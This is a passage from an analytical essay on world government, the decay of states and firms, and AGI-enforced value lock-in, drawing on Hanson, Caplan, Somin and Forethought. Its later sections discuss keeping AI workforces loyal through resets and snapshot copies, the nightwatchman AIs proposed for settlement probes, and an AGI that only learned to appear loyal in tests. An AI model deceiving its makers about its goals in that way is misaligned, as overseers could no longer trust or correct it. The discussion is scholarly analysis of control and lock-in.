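If p is 0.1 and each part affects three others, one change leads to about 1.4 changes in total, including the first. The total rises to 5 if each part affects eight others, and to 10 if it affects nine. At ten, the sum has no limit, so a small change can spread through much of the program. A programmer who adds one connection per part each year would notice little for several years and then find the program almost impossible to alter.

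Hanson thinks laws become entangled in much the same way, though they can be simplified. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified in the sixth century, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Hanson thinks individual firms and empires rot too. He contrasts these with the biosphere, which has kept producing new forms of life, and with industries that have many different firms, which keep producing new products. Industries with only a few firms innovate much less, as do some under strict, globally coordinated regulation. His example is nuclear power.

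Hanson's worry applies even without a formal world government. Officials and experts in different countries already follow similar policies on medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, because few want to stray far from the international consensus. If the consensus is wrong, hardly any country will be trying an alternative that might reveal the mistake.

### Do states and firms decay with age?

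The best evidence that governments decay as they age comes from Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*. The paper uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. It covers 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off, unlike the risk of death in people, which doubles about every six or seven years. This levelling off allowed a few states to last much longer than usual.

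Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database, which covers 291 polities. In an earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS)*, Samuel Arbesman found instead that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. With so few cases, he could easily have missed a moderate rise in risk with age.

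The levelling off is harder to interpret than the rise. Suppose half of all states are fragile, with a 1 percent risk of ending each year, and half are robust, with a 0.2 percent risk. The average risk starts at 0.6 percent. After 300 years, about 92 percent of the surviving states are robust, and the average has fallen to 0.27 percent although no state has become safer. Because the loss of fragile states lowers the average in this way, individual states may be growing weaker even when the measured average stays level. The rise in the first two centuries can't come from this sorting, so it is better evidence of ageing.

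But the end of a state can mean anything from a complete collapse, with the loss of government and written records, to the arrival of a new ruling elite. The dates are sometimes doubtful too. A historian could date an ending to 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Turks did. Scheffer and colleagues used a range of estimates to allow for this. The possible causes they give include growing inequality, damage to the environment, increasing complexity, and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. Of these, only complexity is close to what Hanson means by rot.

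Nearly all these states also had rivals, so it is unclear how they would have fared alone. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states in the Old World. About 30 percent of the simulated states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If the two risks were constant and independent, removing the neighbours would make states last more than three times as long. However, the largest simulated empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, all collapsed from within and did not last correspondingly long.

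They did so because the number of people who wanted elite positions kept growing until it exceeded the number of positions. This mechanism was an assumption of the model, not a finding, and it might not apply to a rich world with a steady or shrinking population. The result does show that a government without rivals can still face dangers that arise inside it.

Evidence about firms is more plentiful and fits the idea of rot less well. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) tracked 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in any year was roughly the same whatever its age, and about half of any group of companies disappeared within about ten years.

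This is an imperfect test. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8 percent. Daepp and colleagues also dated a company's birth from its first sales report in their database, so a firm that had operated privately for a century could count as new. And the death rate might be constant because two opposite trends offset each other, if firms became more rigid with age but also more experienced. Still, the two trends would have to cancel out quite exactly, and Daepp and colleagues found the same flat pattern for mergers as for other endings.

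Hanson knows that firms' death rates stay flat as they age. He bases his claim that firms rot on the slower growth of older ones, citing Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi's *Firm Age, Productivity, and Intangible Capital* (2020). They found that, among Japanese firms with at least 50 employees, growth in sales, staff and equipment falls with age and reaches zero around 30 to 40 years after founding. But they also found that older firms produce more from the same inputs. Much of the gain seems to come from what they call organizational capital, roughly a firm's accumulated knowledge of how to do its work.

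The growth figures don't show that firms rot, because a firm that has stopped growing may have reached a suitable size. Hanson would need evidence that old firms adapt worse when circumstances change. That may well be true, and Gwern's observation that successful companies grow sluggish and lose to outsiders suggests the same.

### Why the biosphere doesn't rot

In Hanson's examples, a system's health seems to depend more on how much competition there is inside it than on pressure from outside rivals. The biosphere has not decayed, though nothing outside competes with it. By his account, firms and computer programs rot despite having plenty of rivals.

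| System | Rivals outside it | Competition among its parts | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Yes | Almost none | Grows rigid until someone replaces it |
| Animal | Yes | Strongly suppressed | Ages and dies |
| Firm | Yes | Limited | Stops growing, but is no likelier to die |
| Industry with many firms | Some | Strong | Keeps innovating |
| Biosphere | None | Strong | Keeps producing new forms |

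When a program or firm rots, outside rivals replace it with a better one, so customers suffer less from the rot. With no outside rivals, a world government that rotted would stay in place until it collapsed or its own people rebuilt it.

A handful of examples can't prove the pattern, and some of them fit it less neatly than the table suggests. Economists often describe the relation between competition and innovation as an inverted U: firms innovate most under moderate competition, because very fierce competition leaves them no profits to spend on research. The biosphere has also had several mass extinctions. And we could not have existed to observe a biosphere that had failed completely, a point Bostrom makes about evolutionary progress in general.

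The biosphere is also a discouraging model for anyone who wants to choose the future. It keeps changing because nobody controls it, and those changes drive species extinct. A world government that allowed this much competition among its parts would not have replaced competition. If it suppressed competition as thoroughly as a body does, it would have to expect to die as bodies do, or find another way to renew itself.

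One reader of Hanson's post suggests a compromise in which a world government would deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to others. The reader argues that centralized systems fail when they control their parts so tightly that the parts can only fail together, and succeed when the parts can act independently, because the survivors can then take over the work of any that fail.

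### A tyranny that nobody could overtake

Rot would be a smaller worry if bad governments reliably ended. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers the possibility that one might last. Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, have so far been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before it was defeated in war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan asks whether such governments are bound to be brief or the world has been lucky.

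His answer, in extracts on Econlib (2005), depends on what happens when a leader dies. A totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader believes in the system as firmly as the last. The safest way to raise such leaders is to keep them from seeing how people live elsewhere. But a state that shuts out the rest of the world falls behind in technology and wealth and becomes vulnerable to its rivals. So it has to let its future leaders learn about other countries, and some of them stop believing in the system.

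A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind rivals, because it would have none. Its future leaders would also have no freer or richer country to compare it with. For this reason, Caplan considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He considers the main technological danger to be anything that makes succession easier, which might include drugs that let a ruler live much longer or tests that screen candidates for loyalty.

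In an extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork, and no statistics could support such a figure, but his reasoning about succession doesn't depend on it.

A reader of the 2005 extracts replied that a world dictator would also lack a foreign enemy, which rulers often use to justify emergency powers. That might make it harder for a tyranny to begin, but it is a weaker reason to expect an established one to end, since a government that already has emergency powers can find enemies at home.

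Caplan's and Hanson's fears are more compatible than they seem. Decay makes a government worse at its work, but it often takes a rival to bring a bad government down. With no rivals, a rigid and incompetent world government might therefore last longer than a country with the same faults, and its people would have to live with it until an internal crisis ended it.

### A competent government of a shrinking world

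Hanson also worries about a world government that doesn't decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that existing forms of government don't seem able to manage a whole world, so a world government built from them probably wouldn't last long. Futarchy, his proposal for government by betting markets, might be far more competent, and everything would then depend on the goals people gave it.

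Suppose a world government were told to preserve itself for as long as possible and to keep its residents happy. It might do both very well. It would spot potential rivals early and prevent them from growing. If cultural drift had led people to have few children but they were content, it would have no reason to interfere. Hanson imagines that it would "shrink us comfortably toward extinction".

If each generation were two thirds the size of the one before and came 30 years after it, a population of 8 billion would fall to a million in about 670 years. In a society that left people alone, the population probably wouldn't fall so far. If one person in 10,000 belonged to a community that kept its customs and grew 1 percent a year, world population would fall to about 80 million after roughly 400 years and then start to rise. By then more than half of all people would belong to the growing community.

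Hanson's scenario therefore requires a government that restrains competition among its own people as well as with outsiders. A government whose main goal was to preserve itself might do that, because it could see a fast-growing community with its own customs as a future rival. It might break up the community's schools long before most residents noticed anything wrong. Less capable governments have often tried to assimilate minorities and failed.

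Voters could improve the goal by adding population to the measure of welfare that the markets predict, but to get the goal right they would have to know in advance everything a civilization needs to last. With many governments, a country that chose the wrong goals would decline and the others could learn from its mistake, whereas a single very capable government would carry out the mistake everywhere.

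### Nowhere else to go

Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports free trade and open borders, opposes world government partly because nobody could leave it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he compares voting in elections with "foot voting", or moving to a place with better policies. One vote has almost no chance of changing an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. People deciding where to move will get what they choose, so they have a strong reason to learn about it first. Voters would find a world government even harder to follow than a national one because they would have to judge its policies on every continent.

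Countries that compete for workers and investment also have some reason to keep taxes moderate and copy successful policies. Somin objects to a planned 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies, endorsed by about 140 governments, because it would weaken this competition. Someone who thinks governments are cutting taxes only to keep up with each other, and that most would rather stop, would welcome the same plan. Competition can discipline governments, but it can also force them into the kind of race that a world government is supposed to end.

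Somin's greatest fear is that a democratic world government would become a dictatorship. He supposes that the risk is only 1 percent a year, which makes the chance of it happening within a century about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Somin gives the figure as 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives the century. The correct figure makes his argument stronger.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that democracy returns. Suppose a democracy has a yearly chance a of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a yearly chance b of becoming a democracy again. In the long run, the share of time that people spend under dictatorship is

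a/(a + b).

If a is 1 percent and b is 2 percent, they spend a third of the time under dictatorship. If b falls to 0.1 percent, that share rises to 91 percent, even though democracy is no more likely to collapse than before. Somin and Caplan both give reasons to expect b to be low under a world government. Foreign armies overthrew the Nazis, and the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, but a world dictatorship would have no foreign countries to invade it or set an example.

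Somin thinks a world government would have far less than a 50 percent chance of becoming totalitarian within its first century or two. He argues that people who want a world government as insurance against unlikely environmental disasters should take this unlikely political disaster just as seriously.

Somin also concedes that a world government might make moving easier. Today, most people can't settle in another country unless it admits them. A world government that abolished border controls could give a farm worker in a poor region far more choice than she has now, if regions still had different policies. Somin doubts that it would allow free movement, since many national governments restrict movement inside their own borders, and he thinks countries could open their borders without a world government.

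### Could a federation keep competition alive?

A federal world government would try to keep the useful part of competition. It would prevent war and whatever else it judged too dangerous, and would leave schools, taxes, family law and most other matters to its regions. People could move between regions, and the regions could copy each other's successes. This would meet several of the objections, because badly governed regions would lose people and one region's harmful customs need not spread to all the others.

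Somin accepts that a federal structure with strong limits on the centre might reduce the danger, but he doubts that the limits would last. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has gained power over time. Crises give it reasons to take on more, and politicians who defend local powers in opposition often stop doing so once they take office. He grants that federalism has still kept many countries less centralized than they would otherwise be.

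Unlike these countries, a world federation would have no foreign wars, which have often led national governments to take over taxes and industry. It would still have pandemics, financial crises and rebellions. It would also lack one restraint on national governments, the risk that an unhappy province might join a neighbour.

How much protection the regions provide depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are 20 regions, and each has a 30 percent chance of falling into serious decline in a given century. If they decline independently, the chance that all of them do so in the same century is less than one in ten billion. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the centre imposes a ruinous policy everywhere. The chance of a general decline is then at least 10 percent, however many regions there are. The same is true if the regions are free to differ but their officials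 all follow one consensus, as Hanson thinks national officials increasingly do.

Competition between regions could also bring back the problem that led people to want a world government. If regions can attract business by allowing minds that do nothing but work, regions that forbid such minds will lose business. The centre would have to ban such practices, so it would need to watch every region and decide which differences are harmless experiments and which are the start of a race. Officials could easily come to see any region that was doing unusually well as a threat.

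Somebody would also have to enforce the limits on the central government's power. If the regions kept armies strong enough to resist it, they could also use them against each other, so rivalry between armed powers would return. If they gave up their armies, the limits would depend on judges, soldiers and officials employed by the central government choosing to obey the constitution when its leaders did not.

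## Could a chosen future be kept in place for good

Even loyal judges, soldiers and officials grow old and hand over to others, who may be less loyal. Some writers think AGI could do these people's work without ageing or changing sides. A world government might then keep the same aims for millions of years.

### Why past rulers failed

Many rulers have wanted to fix their society's religion or form of government permanently, but their deaths usually prevented it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives the example of Mary I of England, who burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and penalized people who stayed away from Anglican services.

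Written rules can remain in force after their authors die, but later readers decide what they mean. The US Constitution has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that this allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that it forbade segregation in public schools, though the wording had not changed. A foreign power can also end a regime while its founder is still alive. Pol Pot's government in Cambodia abolished religion and purged its own party, but a Vietnamese invasion ended it after less than four years.

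Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds that rulers could never watch everything, that changes in climate or resources could upset their plans, and that most of today's governments want to improve their societies rather than keep them unchanged. He thinks technology could weaken all these sources of change except attack from outside, since societies with very advanced technology could still attack each other. Digital people, for example, need not age, and whoever controlled the computers they ran on could see everything they did.

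Even a small risk of losing the chosen aims at each change of ruler adds up. With a new ruler every 25 years, a million years would bring 40,000 successions. For the aims to have an even chance of surviving them all, the risk at each one could be no more than about 1 in 58,000.

### How AGI might hold an aim fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and for institutions to pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are not forecasting that anyone will do this. Forethought describes how a dominant power might do it.

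The government first writes a constitution of any complexity and trains an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. What the AGI has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, which a computer can copy exactly. The copies would preserve an interpreter of the constitution as well as its words, while a book would leave interpretation to its readers. This step assumes that training gave the AGI the goal its makers intended. If it had only learned to appear loyal in tests, the copies would preserve that too, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell the difference.

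The government then stores the weights in many places, so that no single fire or war can destroy them all. People or machines have to keep replacing the hardware.

To enforce the constitution, the AGI could run the country itself, or the government could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. The government would also have to stop anyone from building robots that don't obey the constitution. This assumes that the government is already more powerful than any rival, and that it can find a secret workshop before the workshop becomes dangerous.

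The AGIs that do the daily work have to learn, and learning changes their weights. The government therefore periodically reloads the original AGI and has it check whether the others still hold their original goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a blunter method, in which a regime saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. Both methods work only if whoever controls the reset doesn't want to load a different model.

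Two countries could build treaty bots in the same way, if each could read the other's AI systems well enough to trust them. The treaty might then stay in force even after both countries came to regret it.

### Errors that copies can and can't repair

Suppose a computer holds a single copy of the aim, and the copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupted in each period. The chance that it survives 1,000 periods is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

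Now suppose three computers hold copies. At the end of each period they compare them, and any copy that differs from the other two gets replaced. The system loses the aim only if at least two copies go wrong in the same period. With p = 0.001, the probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

which comes to about 0.3 percent over 1,000 periods. More copies make the system safer still:

| Copies | Chance of failure in 1,000 periods | Chance of failure in 1,000,000 periods |
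|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.0000035% | 0.0035% |

Copies are of little use without regular repair. If the three computers voted only at the end of the 1,000 periods, each copy would by then have a 63 percent chance of being corrupt. There would be a 69 percent chance that at least two were corrupt, which is worse than the 63 percent risk of keeping one copy.

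These figures also assume that errors strike each copy independently. Suppose each period also carries a one in 100,000 chance that something damages every copy at once, such as a fault in the program that compares them. This adds about 1 percentage point to the risk of failure over 1,000 periods, more than three times the risk from independent errors with three copies. Over a million periods, it makes failure almost certain, however many copies there are.

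Voting can't correct a mistake in the original either. If the founders meant happiness and the AGI learned to value smiles, every copy will value smiles and comparing them will reveal no error. Someone would have to notice the mistake and change the aim, but the system exists to stop later people who think they know better from doing that.

### Old aims in a new world

Hanson raises a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He argues that an immortal being need not have stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. People change their values within one lifetime. Software can also last indefinitely, yet people keep changing what it does, and it degrades over time.

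Finnveden and colleagues' scheme relies on having an exact copy to consult, as well as on immortality. A nation has no such copy of its founders. A program that nobody edits stays the same even if the world around it changes, so an AGI would have less difficulty preserving its aim than applying it.

Suppose the constitution gives each person one vote and forbids killing. Later, people learn to copy their minds. The government now has to decide whether someone with a thousand copies gets a thousand votes, and whether deleting an hour-old copy counts as killing. If the founders never considered these questions, there may be no fact about what they wanted.

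The government could ask the original AGI, but the AGI would first have to learn about the new world, which might change its values. To limit these changes and keep them from accumulating, the government could use a fresh copy for each case, teach it only what the case requires and delete it afterwards. Two fresh copies might still give opposite rulings if they learned the facts in different orders. The government could pick one ruling and stick to it, but the original aim would then only partly determine the outcome.

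New cases would be rarer in a world where little changed. Karnofsky imagines virtual environments that reset whenever any key feature changes, though he finds the prospect frightening. Forethought expects surprises to become rarer anyway as civilization runs out of major things to invent. But AGI might first bring many new technologies within a few years or decades, so the hardest cases for any fixed aims would come early.

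### Competition to keep one's values

Shulman and Christiano responded to the problem of value erosion by arguing that agents could compete now and act on their values later. This works only if they still have the same values later. An agent that wants its successors to share its aims has to test each new design before relying on it and be cautious about sending copies where it can't supervise them. Competition may therefore favour agents that care less about keeping their values, since they can skip these precautions.

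Suppose three AI systems copy themselves under different policies. In each generation, some copies lose the original aim but still multiply as fast as the rest.

| Policy | Copies each generation | Share that keep the aim | Descendants after ten generations | Descendants with the original aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 2 | 99.9% | 1,024 | 1,014 |
| Fairly careful | 3 | 90% | 59,049 | 20,589 |
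| Reckless | 4 | 60% | 1,048,576 | 6,340 |

The fairly careful system has the most descendants with its original aim, so a system can be too careful even if it pursues only that aim. The reckless system has by far the most descendants, but more than 99 percent of them have a different aim, and the other two systems would have to compete with them.

The result depends on agents having room to grow. If all resources were taken and each agent could leave only one successor on average, 99 percent of the very careful system's descendants would still have its aim after ten generations, compared with 35 percent for the fairly careful system and 0.6 percent for the reckless one. The pressure against stable values should therefore be strongest where there is unclaimed territory, or where engineers have just discovered a new way to build minds that nobody knows how to check.

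People who expect stable values reply that AI systems, unlike people, can copy themselves exactly and inspect each other's minds. Precautions might then take so few resources that careful systems would grow almost as fast as reckless ones. But biology is only part of the reason human values change. Governments differ greatly in how hard they try to impose their values, and the strictest are not the most powerful today. This is fairly weak evidence about AGI, though, because no strict government has been able to read its citizens' minds.

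A world government could forbid reckless copying. The pressure would then matter mainly if several powers remained, or if some of the government's own people moved beyond its reach.

### Colonies beyond the reach of government

Hanson predicts in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a strong world government would be tempted to ban the settlement of other stars, at least beyond some manageable distance. By then it might be limiting population, managing competition between firms and preventing values from drifting. Independent colonies could abandon all these policies and outcompete industries at home. They would also lower the status of the people who ran the central government.

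Governing the colonies from Earth would be very difficult. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a colony there would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth. A colony on the far side of the galaxy would wait more than 100,000 years. One of Hanson's readers asks why a governor and garrison 25 light-years away should keep obeying when nobody could replace or resupply them for generations.

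Hanson also points out that one lasting failure could undo every success, because a single colony that escaped control could expand without limit. If there are 1,000 colonies and each has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking away for good, the chance of at least one doing so is 63 percent, the same as for the single copy of the aim. Each added colony therefore makes the empire less safe, unlike extra copies in an archive, most of which would have to fail together to cause a loss.

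Enforcing a ban might be easier than governing colonies, but the government could never stop watching for violations. Forethought estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Nobody could launch such a fleet soon, because one minute of the sun's output equals nearly 40 million years of humanity's present energy use, but rebels would need only one probe to break the ban.

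Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending an enforcer with the settlers. If someone conquered a galaxy, the neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years, and might then choose not to intervene. Each probe would therefore carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", to prevent a few serious crimes, including seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale, and setting off anything that could destroy the universe. The nightwatchman would stay stronger than everyone else in the colony and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

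If all nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could endanger every colony. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design is faulty. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs has such a flaw is 9.6 percent. Using different designs is worthwhile if a flaw ruins only the colonies that use the flawed design, but not if a single rogue colony could destroy everything.

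Forethought also wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the code, for example when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. But an update can't travel faster than light, so colonies would follow different versions of the code for thousands of years, and anyone who learned to forge updates could rewrite it. A code that nobody could update would be safe from forgery, but its mistakes could never be fixed. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies out of each other's reach.

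### Meeting other civilizations

A government that kept its people at home would be weak if it ever met a civilization that had expanded. Hanson thinks such a meeting is likely. Because humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe, he argues that there are "grabby" civilizations elsewhere, which spread and fill the space around them, and that our descendants would meet them in about a billion years. He therefore thinks that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time could not expect to rule forever.

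Hanson's date comes from a theoretical argument, and Karnofsky notes that there are no signs of intelligent life beyond Earth. A billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history. A government that kept its aims for that long would have succeeded by almost any standard, except perhaps that of someone who cares equally about every age of the universe.

The effects of a ban on space settlement may matter more than the later arrival of other civilizations. Hanson expects a world government to impose such a ban and then slowly rot, "eventually dragging civilization down with them", as he writes on Overcoming Bias. If he is right, there would be no colonies to carry on after the collapse.

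### Lasting effects short of perfect control

Forethought mainly argues that events in this century could easily go either way, and could predictably change how good the future is for a meaningful fraction of the time civilization lasts. It calls this persistent path-dependence, which is a weaker claim than perfect permanence.

Forethought prefers this idea to lock-in, which it finds hard to define. A dictator who could change the laws at any time, but never wants to, has not made change impossible, yet most people would want to call this lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues' definition avoids the problem. They say a feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before, and only a much smaller set of outcomes is still likely. This allows for continued change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its institutions might later change a great deal,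 but the distant future could still depend on which country it was.

Some of the ways Forethought considers for keeping a future in place would work through people as well as machines. It imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A regime might also design new citizens to approve of it, and then it would hardly need to watch them. Even a democracy could do some harm by designing every new mind to share the moral views of the time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses as older generations die, and moral progress may work the same way.

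A government might not need such technology at the start if it could hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, use those to secure another 40, and so on. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each stage has a 10 percent chance of failure, the government has only a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 stages, but those stages would cover more than 10 million years. If it also halves the risk at every stage, starting from 10 percent, its chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. Both figures depend on governments getting better at holding power the longer they have it. Premodern states got worse at it, at least for their first two centuries.

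Karnofsky suggests another reason to expect lock-in eventually. An open society could lock itself in during any year, and once it has, it may never reopen. If the yearly chance of lock-in is 0.1 percent, the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is again 63 percent. He doesn't think lock-in is certain. He says competition might instead continue and fill the galaxy with hard-working, aggressive beings, or people might deliberately protect diversity and keep the future unpredictable.

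Forethought expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. The figure is a personal judgement that depends heavily on AGI arriving soon. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can substantially influence the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

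However, an effect can last without anybody having chosen it. Some animal features have lasted hundreds of millions of years despite fierce competition. Forethought suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the distant future, if their country developed superintelligence first and built AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas. The founders chose those ideas but could not have chosen how a superintelligent government would use them.

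### Fixing aims, procedures or a ban on rivals

The danger of fixing something permanently depends on what is fixed. A government could fix particular aims, such as a measure of welfare. Stored copies and resets are well suited to preserving them, but a mistake in the aims would also be permanent. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that trying to lock in today's best guesses could preserve errors we can't yet see.

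A government could instead fix a procedure for revising its aims. Under the US Constitution, for example, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must approve it. An agreement can also include a date for its own replacement. Forethought recommends this for any coalition that builds AGI, reasoning that people would design a world government much better after more thought and with AGI to help them. Its precedent for such an agreement is the satellite organization Intelsat, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973.

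A fixed procedure allows people to correct mistakes, but nobody can know in advance where it will lead. It can also fail even when everyone follows it. If rulers design the voters, for example, every vote will go the way the rulers want. To prevent this, the procedure would have to protect people's ability to disagree, so at least one aim could never be open to revision.

MacAskill calls a similar difficulty the lock-in paradox. People may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He hopes for a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which people in a safe and stable world debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that any power able to restrain competition for that long might end up fixing values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition,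 and he doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much.

The least ambitious option is to make only a ban on rivals permanent. Forethought's nightwatchmen come close to this. A ban is easier to enforce than a broad aim, because a machine can more easily check whether someone has launched a forbidden probe than whether people are living well. But a ban would leave the rest of the future open. Cultures could still drift, factions could still grow at each other's expense, and the world might end up somewhere almost nobody wanted. Even this single rule would need an enforcer that no one could overthrow, and if the rule's makers had defined "rival" too broadly, later generations would have nobody to appeal to.
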